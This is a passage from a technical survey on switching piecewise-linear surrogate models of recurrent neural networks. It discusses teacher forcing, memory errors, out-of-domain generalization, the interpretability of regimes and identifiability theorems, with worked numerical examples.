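None of these measures is a direct test of fixed points. When Tamura and Tanaka reduced networks trained on chaotic systems, the reduced models reproduced attractor distributions better than equally small networks trained directly. The reduced models also recovered about 99% of the fixed points for the three-scroll Chua circuit, 96% for four scrolls and 81% for five, but only 22% for the Dadras system. The large Dadras networks had misplaced some fixed points before they were reduced, so the reduction was not the only cause.

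### When a better fit gives worse dynamics

Training rarely optimizes these long-run measures. AL-RNNs trained on chaotic systems need teacher forcing, which regularly overwrites their states with real data. The loss measures prediction errors along this corrected path, not in a free run.

Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, examine the mismatch for switching surrogates. The forced run follows a single sequence of regimes, but when the state is close to a border between regimes and the data are noisy, another sequence might explain the data equally well. They built a probabilistic version of the AL-RNN, in which each ReLU is on or off with a probability that depends on its unit's value. The model's likelihood averages over all possible regime sequences.

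They first compared the curvature of the two training objectives, meaning how quickly each gets worse as the parameters move away from their fitted values. High curvature suggests that the data determine the parameters precisely. With one uncertain choice between two regimes, and switching probabilities that do not depend on the parameters in question, averaging reduces the curvature by

$$p(1-p)\,(s_1 - s_0)(s_1 - s_0)^\top.$$

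Here $p$ is the probability of the first regime given the data, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the gradients of the log-likelihood under the two regimes. The reduction is largest when the regimes are equally probable and their gradients differ greatly. A loss computed along only one regime sequence omits this reduction.

In AL-RNNs trained on Lorenz data, the total curvature of the teacher-forcing loss was about 10 to 1,000 times that of the likelihood. Error bars on a regime's parameters could therefore be far too narrow if they were computed from the teacher-forcing curvature. But the excess was confined to a few directions in parameter space, and at least 90% of directions had no more curvature under teacher forcing than under the likelihood. The gap also tended to be larger when the regimes were more uncertain, but this was mostly explained by differences in observation noise.

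In the second experiment, Herz and colleagues tested whether a higher likelihood gives better dynamics. They took 12 AL-RNNs trained by teacher forcing and tuned them to raise the probability of short windows of data, given the first observation in each window. They used five window lengths from 16 to 200 steps. In one version they adjusted only the assumed noise levels, and in another they also adjusted the networks' weights.

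Adjusting the weights gave the highest likelihood on held-out data but made the long-run behaviour worse. The attractor distributions matched less closely, and the largest Lyapunov exponent, which had been close to the correct value, fell far below it. In one example, a surrogate that had reproduced the Lorenz attractor well collapsed onto a periodic orbit.

The short windows may be part of the reason. An error in the Lorenz system takes more than 100 steps to grow by a factor of $e$, so a model can predict even a 200-step window well without having the right attractor. Herz and colleagues also switched off the noise when they tested the tuned models, which might exaggerate the damage, since a model fitted with noise may need it to keep moving. The experiment covers only the Lorenz system, but it gives a reason to run any likelihood-fitted surrogate, including an rSLDS, freely before drawing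 conclusions from its regimes.

### Continuous memory

When a network stores a continuous quantity, a tiny error in one of the surrogate's eigenvalues can erase the memory. Suppose the network holds a value exactly, $h_t = h_{t-1}$, but the surrogate has a slope of 0.99. After 100 steps, the surrogate retains only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$, or about 37%, of the value. With a slope of 1.01, the value would instead grow by 170%. To retain at least 90% over $T$ steps, the slope can be at most about $0.105/T$ below 1, which is 0.001 for 100 steps.

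Adding regimes can replace this loss with a misleading set of discrete memories. Suppose that the stored value lies between 0 and 1, and the surrogate is

$$G(h) = \begin{cases} 0.25 + 0.99\,(h - 0.25) & \text{if } h < 0.5,\\ 0.75 + 0.99\,(h - 0.75) & \text{if } h \ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

The surrogate's one-step error never exceeds 0.0025, but it has only two stable memories, at 0.25 and 0.75, while the network can hold any value in the range. In the surrogate, a stored value of 0.4 drifts to 0.305 in 100 steps. An analyst who looked only at the surrogate's fixed points would wrongly conclude that the network stores one bit.

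The theory of piecewise-linear networks does not settle such cases. The theorems on symbol sequences do not apply when an eigenvalue has magnitude 1, and the bound of one regime per fixed point does not cover lines of fixed points.

A surrogate whose eigenvalue is only close to 1 can still be adequate in practice if its memory lasts long enough for the task. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, it loses 22% of a stored value over a 25-step trial, which may be tolerable, but 83% over a 175-word review.

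### States and inputs outside the training data

A surrogate fitted to trajectories may have no information about regions those trajectories did not reach. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove that, for systems with several attractors, infinitely many smooth systems can match the true one perfectly in the basins that supplied the data and still differ from it by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. Changing the loss function does not help, because all these systems fit the data equally well.

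One study trained three widely used kinds of model on a version of the Duffing oscillator with two stable resting points. It trained each kind 50 times on four trajectories from one basin of attraction. The models reproduced those trajectories but generally failed in the other basin, and more data from the first basin did not help. The same kinds of model could learn both basins when the data covered both, so lack of capacity did not cause the failure.

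Training on data from one basin can destroy correct behaviour in another. Göring and colleagues took 20 models that reproduced both basins and retrained each of them 20 times on data from only one. The error in the omitted basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the other hardly changed. The original solutions were saddle points of the loss, and removing data gave training more directions in which to leave them. The usual starting weights also favour a single attractor. When the researchers increased the variance of these weights, untrained networks had more varied attractors but became almost impossible to train. Some of these tests used piecewise-linear recurrent networks, so the problem also affects switching surrogates.

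There is an exception when the form of the equations is known. SINDy, which builds equations from a list of candidate terms, can recover the whole Duffing system from data in one basin if the list includes the right terms. Göring and colleagues prove that a single trajectory is then enough, unless it is a special one that leaves the equations ambiguous. If the list lacks the cubic term of the Duffing equations, SINDy's model is at best correct only near the data.

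Researchers can start a trained network from any state, which they cannot do with a brain. The runs used to fit a surrogate of a flip-flop network should therefore begin near all eight memories and between them. Methods based on Jacobians can also describe basins that no recorded trial entered, provided the search finds the fixed points in those basins.

Göring and colleagues propose an error measure that compares the long-run behaviour of the surrogate and the original system from starting states throughout the state space. They prove that if the surrogate lacks one of the system's attractors, this error is proportional to the volume of the missing basin. A test based on one long run within a single basin could fail to detect the missing attractor.

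An input held at a new level is harder to test by sampling starting states, because it changes the system itself and can create or remove fixed points. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study a similar problem, in which one surrogate learns a family of systems that differ in some physical parameter. If $l$ is the surrogate's internal number for that parameter, a fixed point $z^*$ moves at the rate

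$$\frac{dz^*}{dl} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial l}.$$

An error in the Jacobian therefore also causes an error in the predicted shift of the fixed point. For a single unit with a slope of 0.99, the inverse 1/(1 − 0.99) is 100. If the surrogate's slope is 0.98, the inverse is 50, and the surrogate predicts half the correct shift.

Trede and colleagues trace failures outside the training range to three sources. First, earlier models let the parameter influence nearly every entry of the Jacobian, although a physical parameter usually affects only a few. Trede and colleagues limit how many entries it can influence. Second, earlier models tied the movement of fixed points to changes in the Jacobian, so the new method uses separate numbers for the Jacobian and for the positions of fixed points. Third, working in discrete time makes the effect of the parameter more complicated than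 in the original equations. To account for this, Trede and colleagues derive a limit on how far the surrogate can reliably extrapolate. Their surrogates accurately predicted behaviour beyond tipping points without any data from the new conditions. The analysis assumes that the parameter enters the equations linearly, perhaps after a change of variable. This is common in physics, but an input to a GRU also acts through the gates, so the method might not transfer to GRUs.

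The strongest test of a fitted surrogate is to intervene in the original system, and neuroscientists have done this for an rSLDS. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, inferred a line attractor in one brain region. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, fitted an rSLDS to activity in the same region while mice watched other mice fight. The model had a slow dimension, along which repeated pulses should add up, and a fast one, along which each pulse should fade. After removing the fighting mice, the researchers used light to activate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Activity built up over successive pulses when they stimulated slow-dimension neurons (eight mice) and returned to baseline when they stimulated fast-dimension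 neurons (seven mice). The fitted model also accumulated the pulses along its slow dimension when given the same input. In a companion study of female mice, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, briefly inhibited neurons in three of the animals. An rSLDS fitted only to the undisturbed activity predicted how the state would return to the line afterwards. The surrogates succeeded under new conditions, but these experiments mainly test the slow and fast dimensions rather than the switching rule. In Vinograd and colleagues' experiment, the build-up also stopped after the third pulse. They suggest that the line attractor covers only a limited part of state space, although a slowly leaking linear mode would also level off under repeated pulses.

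## How interpretable the linear pieces are

A surrogate can respond correctly to every disturbance and still explain nothing, since an exact copy of the network would do the same. A switching surrogate should also be easier to understand than the network. The case for using one as an explanation has four premises:

1. Each regime is linear, so an analyst can understand it completely.
2. There are few regimes.
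3. The analyst can also understand the switching rule.
4. The regimes belong to the network and are not an accident of the fitting.

If all four hold and the surrogate is faithful, an analyst who understands the surrogate also understands the network.

### Solving a regime and explaining it

A regime of a 100-unit network has 100 modes. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors give its exact behaviour, but the analyst still has to work out what each mode contributes to the task. If a readout with weights $c$ produces the output, the effect of an input $u$ on the output $k$ steps later is

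$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\,(c^\top r_a)(\ell_a^\top B u).$$

A mode usually matters only if it lasts long enough, receives some of the input and affects the readout. In the co-trained integration network, these criteria left one important mode per context. Interpreting that mode as a "running sum of the relevant evidence" required knowledge of the task, because the matrix alone does not show what the inputs represent.

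Reading modes one at a time can also mislead. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both modes decay, and their right eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.01), are nearly parallel. A pulse of (0, 1) is the difference between two displacements of about 100 units, one along each eigenvector. They almost cancel at first, but one fades slightly faster than the other. As a result, the first unit's value rises to 3.7 after nine steps before it declines, which a reader could not predict from the eigenvalues alone.

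Nor does a complete understanding of each regime guarantee an understanding of the whole surrogate. Consider two regimes with the matrices

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the eigenvalues are 0.5, so every displacement eventually fades if either regime acts alone. If the regimes alternate, a displacement can grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. The surrogate's stability therefore depends on the switching rule.

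The regimes also need labels. Brenner and colleagues looked for them in brain-imaging data from people who performed three cognitive tasks, with periods of rest and instruction in between. For each of ten people, they trained ten AL-RNNs with two ReLUs, and added a decoder that predicted the current stage of the experiment from the two ReLU units. They then matched the four regimes to the four stages in the way that fitted best. On average, the regime indicated the correct stage at 78% of time points. The decoder's design may account for part of this agreement. Because it has no constant term, the boundaries between its predictions all meet where both units are zero, which is also where the boundaries between the regimes meet.

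### How many regimes are too many

The smallest AL-RNNs for the Rössler and Lorenz systems have two or three regimes, few enough to study one by one. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider, 2024) used 100 to 200 matrices for datasets of a million points, including data from the Lorenz system. Two hundred three-by-three matrices contain 1,800 numbers, so they are harder to interpret than the Lorenz equations they approximate, which have only three parameters and two nonlinear terms.

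The number of linear pieces can also make a surrogate look more complicated than it is. The sentiment network's hundreds of fixed points lay along one curve, so a single number, the position on the curve, identified each linearization. A continuum of regimes is interpretable if the matrices stay nearly the same along it or change in a simple way. An analyst can check this by plotting the leading eigenvalues and the directions of their eigenvectors against position.

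The methods differ in whether they favour a small number of regimes. Brenner and colleagues limit the number of ReLUs directly. When they instead penalized nonlinear units during training on the Lorenz system, they again arrived at two ReLUs. Smith and colleagues say that the JSLDS automatically determines how many switches a task requires. However, its loss has no term that discourages extra expansion points, so the set it learns may be simple, as on the flip-flop task, or complicated.

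### Which switching rules are readable

The table ranks four switching rules from the easiest to read to the hardest.

| Switching rule | What determines the regime | Main difficulty for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest fixed point | Distances to the fixed points | The rule may choose a poor approximation |
| Flat boundaries | Which side of each boundary the state is on | Hard to picture beyond three dimensions |
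| A few ReLU signs | Which ReLU units are positive | The units may not match anything measurable |
| Learned perceptron | The output of a second neural network | The rule itself needs an explanation |

The nearest-point rule is the easiest because the fixed points determine it completely. A state $h$ is closer to $h_i^*$ than to $h_j^*$ when

$$(h_j^* - h_i^*)^\top h < \tfrac12\bigl(\lVert h_j^*\rVert^2 - \lVert h_i^*\rVert^2\bigr),$$

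so its boundaries are flat too, but the analyst has no further parameters to interpret. Each boundary in an rSLDS adds its own weights and a constant, which makes three numbers with two latent dimensions.

The boundary of a ReLU regime has an even simpler formula, since it lies where one unit equals zero. But in an AL-RNN, the ReLU units are usually separate from the units that represent the measured variables, so two moments that look the same in the measurements can belong to different regimes. Brenner and colleagues tested how often this happens in larger AL-RNNs that closely reproduced the two chaotic attractors. Only 6% of pairs of points that were close together in the measured variables were in different regimes for the Rössler system, and 4% for the Lorenz system. In these two cases, an analyst could therefore describe the regimes fairly well in terms of the measured variables.

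The JSLDS replaces an opaque network with linear pieces that can be read, but the perceptron that switches between them is itself opaque. For the 100-unit flip-flop network, a two-layer perceptron has 20,200 parameters, compared with about 32,000 in the GRU it helps to explain. Someone who can read every Jacobian may still be unable to say why the surrogate chose one expansion point over another. After training, an analyst could try replacing the perceptron with a rule based on flat boundaries and repeating the rollout. If the error hardly rose, the simpler rule would adequately explain the switching.

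González Laiz and colleagues choose the matrix that best predicts the next state. This rule is easy to understand, but it requires knowing the next state, so it can be used to divide a recording into regimes but not to run the surrogate forward from a new starting point.

### When data determine the regimes

Suppose that an analyst records a two-dimensional system whose state always lies on the horizontal axis and shrinks by 10% per step. Every matrix of the form

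$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & a \\ 0 & b \end{pmatrix}$$

reproduces the recording. The data therefore leave $a$ and $b$ open, and $b$ is one of the eigenvalues. A model is *identifiable* if such ambiguity disappears with unlimited data, so that any two versions that fit perfectly have the same regimes apart from harmless differences.

One harmless difference is the numbering of the regimes. Another arises when the analyst never observes the hidden state directly and so cannot know its coordinates. If $m_k(x)$ is the average next state in regime $k$, two equivalent versions of a model are related by

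$$m_k(x) = S\,m'_{\pi(k)}\bigl(S^{-1}(x - c)\bigr) + c,$$

where $\pi$ renumbers the regimes, $S$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a shift. For linear regimes, $S$ turns a matrix $M$ into $S M S^{-1}$. This preserves the eigenvalues, and it also preserves the amount of an input that enters each mode. It does not preserve angles, so two modes that are perpendicular in one version may not be in the other. An analyst who records a network's own hidden states knows the coordinates, which leaves only the numbering open.

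In *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023) proved identifiability for systems in which switching does not depend on the continuous state. The next state must have a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance are analytic functions of the current state. An analytic function's values in one small region determine it everywhere. Any two regimes must have different starting distributions and must differ in mean or covariance at some state. Under these conditions, data on the states determine the regimes up to renumbering. If the analyst instead observes the states through a continuous, piecewise-linear, one-to-one function, the result holds up to an affine change of coordinates.

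The proof treats a recording of $T$ steps as a mixture of up to $K^T$ trajectory distributions, one for each sequence of regimes. Under the conditions, none of these distributions is a weighted sum of the others, so only one mixture can produce the data. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) extends the result to regimes in which the next state depends on several earlier states.

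In simulations with three regimes and up to 100 observed dimensions, the fitted models recovered the regimes almost perfectly. But Balsells-Rodas and colleagues warn that the fitting methods are very sensitive to their settings, and that models of high-dimensional data often end up using only some of the available regimes. Identifiability guarantees that a perfect fit would have the right regimes, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that fit.

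### Identifiability when the state controls switching

Most surrogates for recurrent networks need a switching rule that depends on the state. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, cover this case. They again assume Gaussian noise and analytic regimes, and their other main conditions are:

- The observations are a smooth, invertible function of the hidden state and some independent noise.
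- At almost every state, every regime has some chance of coming next, given a suitable previous regime.
- In some region of state space, every regime is more likely than not to persist for another step.
- For each regime, some history in that region makes it the most probable one, and all these histories end at the same state.
- The regimes differ enough in their noise, or in their average movements where the noise is equal, that a mixture of other regimes cannot imitate any one of them.
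- In at least one regime, the Jacobian of the average movement is invertible at some state.

The data then determine the hidden states up to an affine change of coordinates if the analyst knows the number of regimes or the switching probabilities are analytic functions of the state. If the probabilities are analytic, the data also determine the regimes and the switching rule, up to renumbering of the regimes. If the noise levels differ between regimes in sufficiently varied ways, the data determine the coordinates up to their order, scale and origin.

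A ball bouncing in a box illustrates the conditions. The hidden state is the ball's position, and the four regimes are its four diagonal directions of travel. The ball can pass through the same position in any of these directions, but its recent path shows which one it is taking. In videos of such a ball, the recurrent model identified the direction perfectly on observed frames and scored 0.932 out of 1 on predicted frames. A version whose switching ignored position scored 0.867 on observed frames and 0.362 on predicted ones. An earlier recurrent model with no identifiability guarantee scored nearly as well as the first, at 0.998 and 0.913, so the benefit came mostly from letting the switching depend on position.

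González Laiz and colleagues use contrastive learning instead. An encoder turns each observation into a hidden state, and a dynamics model predicts the next one. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the true next state than to states taken from random moments in the recording. They assume that the update rule is one-to-one and covers the whole state space, the noise is Gaussian, no two states produce the same observation, and training on unlimited data reaches the best possible loss. Under these assumptions, they prove that the method recovers the hidden states and their update rule up to an affine change of coordinates. They argue that their result for linear systems applies to each regime of a switching system, but they do not prove a separate theorem for the switching case.

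The method explained 99.5% of the variance in the hidden states of simulated switching systems, and about 94% for the Lorenz system, which has no true linear regimes. But on the Lorenz system, the fitted dynamics were not meaningfully better than a model that predicts no change. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, credit the method with identifying "the underlying switching manifold". The Lorenz result does not support that description for smooth nonlinear systems, because recovering hidden states accurately does not show that the regimes are meaningful.

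### Whether a trained network meets the conditions

The 2026 theorem requires every regime to be possible at almost every state, so it does not apply to a network whose state alone determines the regime. An AL-RNN is one such network, because the signs of its ReLU units determine the regime. The theorem does not apply to the nearest-point rule for the same reason.

Even a probabilistic rule can fail to meet the theorem's condition, which requires a region where every regime is more likely than not to persist. The recurrence-only rSLDS fails because it ignores the previous regime. A regime's chance of persisting at a given state is therefore its probability at that state, and these probabilities sum to 1, so at most one regime can have a chance above one half.

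This failure matters less if the analyst records the hidden states directly. In the recurrence-only model, the next state then follows a mixture of $K$ Gaussians given the current state, and such a mixture determines its components and their weights. For an AL-RNN, the analyst can identify the regimes from the update function, because its slope changes at their borders. The difficult conditions mainly apply to models that must also infer the hidden states, as with brain recordings.

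Determinism is another obstacle, because without noise the states may stay within a few directions, as in the horizontal-axis example. For a trained network, an analyst can overcome this by adding noise or starting runs from displaced states, and can then learn the update as accurately as necessary.

GRUs and tanh networks have smooth updates, so they have no true linear regimes to recover, even if the update is known exactly. The theorems assume that a switching system generated the data, which is not the case for these networks. For example, suppose a network remembers an angle on a perfectly symmetric ring of fixed points. A surrogate could divide the ring into six regimes of 60 degrees each, but rotating all the borders by 10 degrees would give an equally accurate surrogate, so the borders are not a property of the network. An analyst should therefore trust only features that all good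 surrogates share.

Rare regimes are also hard to estimate from limited data. Wang and Tyagi (2026), in *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, derived error bounds that depend on the expected number of steps spent in each regime. If a regime governs 1% of a 10,000-step recording, the analyst has only about 100 steps to estimate it from. Regimes that carry the state from one memory to another may be this rare, even though they are essential to the explanation. Wang and Tyagi assume that the analyst knows which regime is active at every step and that switching is random and independent of the state, so their bounds do not cover a network whose state controls the switching.

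### Agreement across retraining

Without a theorem, an analyst can refit the model and check whether the same regimes appear. Brenner and colleagues trained 20 AL-RNNs of the smallest adequate size on each of the two chaotic systems. The regimes covered almost the same parts of the attractor every time, and the transition graphs were identical. The fixed points and the largest eigenvalue magnitudes differed very little between runs.

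Standard piecewise-linear networks, in which every unit has a ReLU, divided the attractor differently from run to run. Part of the contrast with networks that have fewer ReLUs may reflect the number of regimes, since there are far fewer ways to divide an attractor into two or three pieces than into dozens. The result still supports limiting the number of ReLUs, because an analyst who interprets individual regimes needs them to be consistent across runs.

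Agreement between runs could also come from a bias that all the runs share. For these two systems, the match between the regimes and the models that Amaral and colleagues built by hand provides independent support. Most trained networks have no such reference. Runs also may not agree on other tasks, since most of the small networks that Tamura and Tanaka trained directly on the flip-flop lacked the right set of stable memories.

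### Two readable accounts of the flip-flop

The flip-flop task shows that regimes can be few, easy to interpret and reproducible without explaining the network being studied. Co-training produces eight marginally stable points, while ordinary training produces stable corners with saddles between them, and both kinds of network perform the task. Retraining cannot show which structure a given network has, because each training method typically produces its own.

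To find out which account fits a network, the analyst has to disturb one of its stored states and measure how much of the disturbance remains. After 25 steps without input, about 53% should remain along a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.975, but almost nothing along one with an eigenvalue of 0.5. The experiment takes a few lines of code and does not depend on how readable either surrogate is.

Linearizing by hand at fixed points avoids this doubt because it leaves the trained network unchanged. Each Jacobian is the network's derivative at a known state, and the analyst can check it by running the network from nearby states. The method is weaker on the other premises, because it may return hundreds of points and the nearest-point rule may assign states to the wrong ones. An rSLDS also leaves the network unchanged, but its matrices are averages over regions whose borders depend on the fit. Analysts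 can therefore use hand linearization to check the other methods. If a surrogate's slopes disagree with the network's Jacobian at one of the network's fixed points, the surrogate is wrong about the network's behavior near that point.
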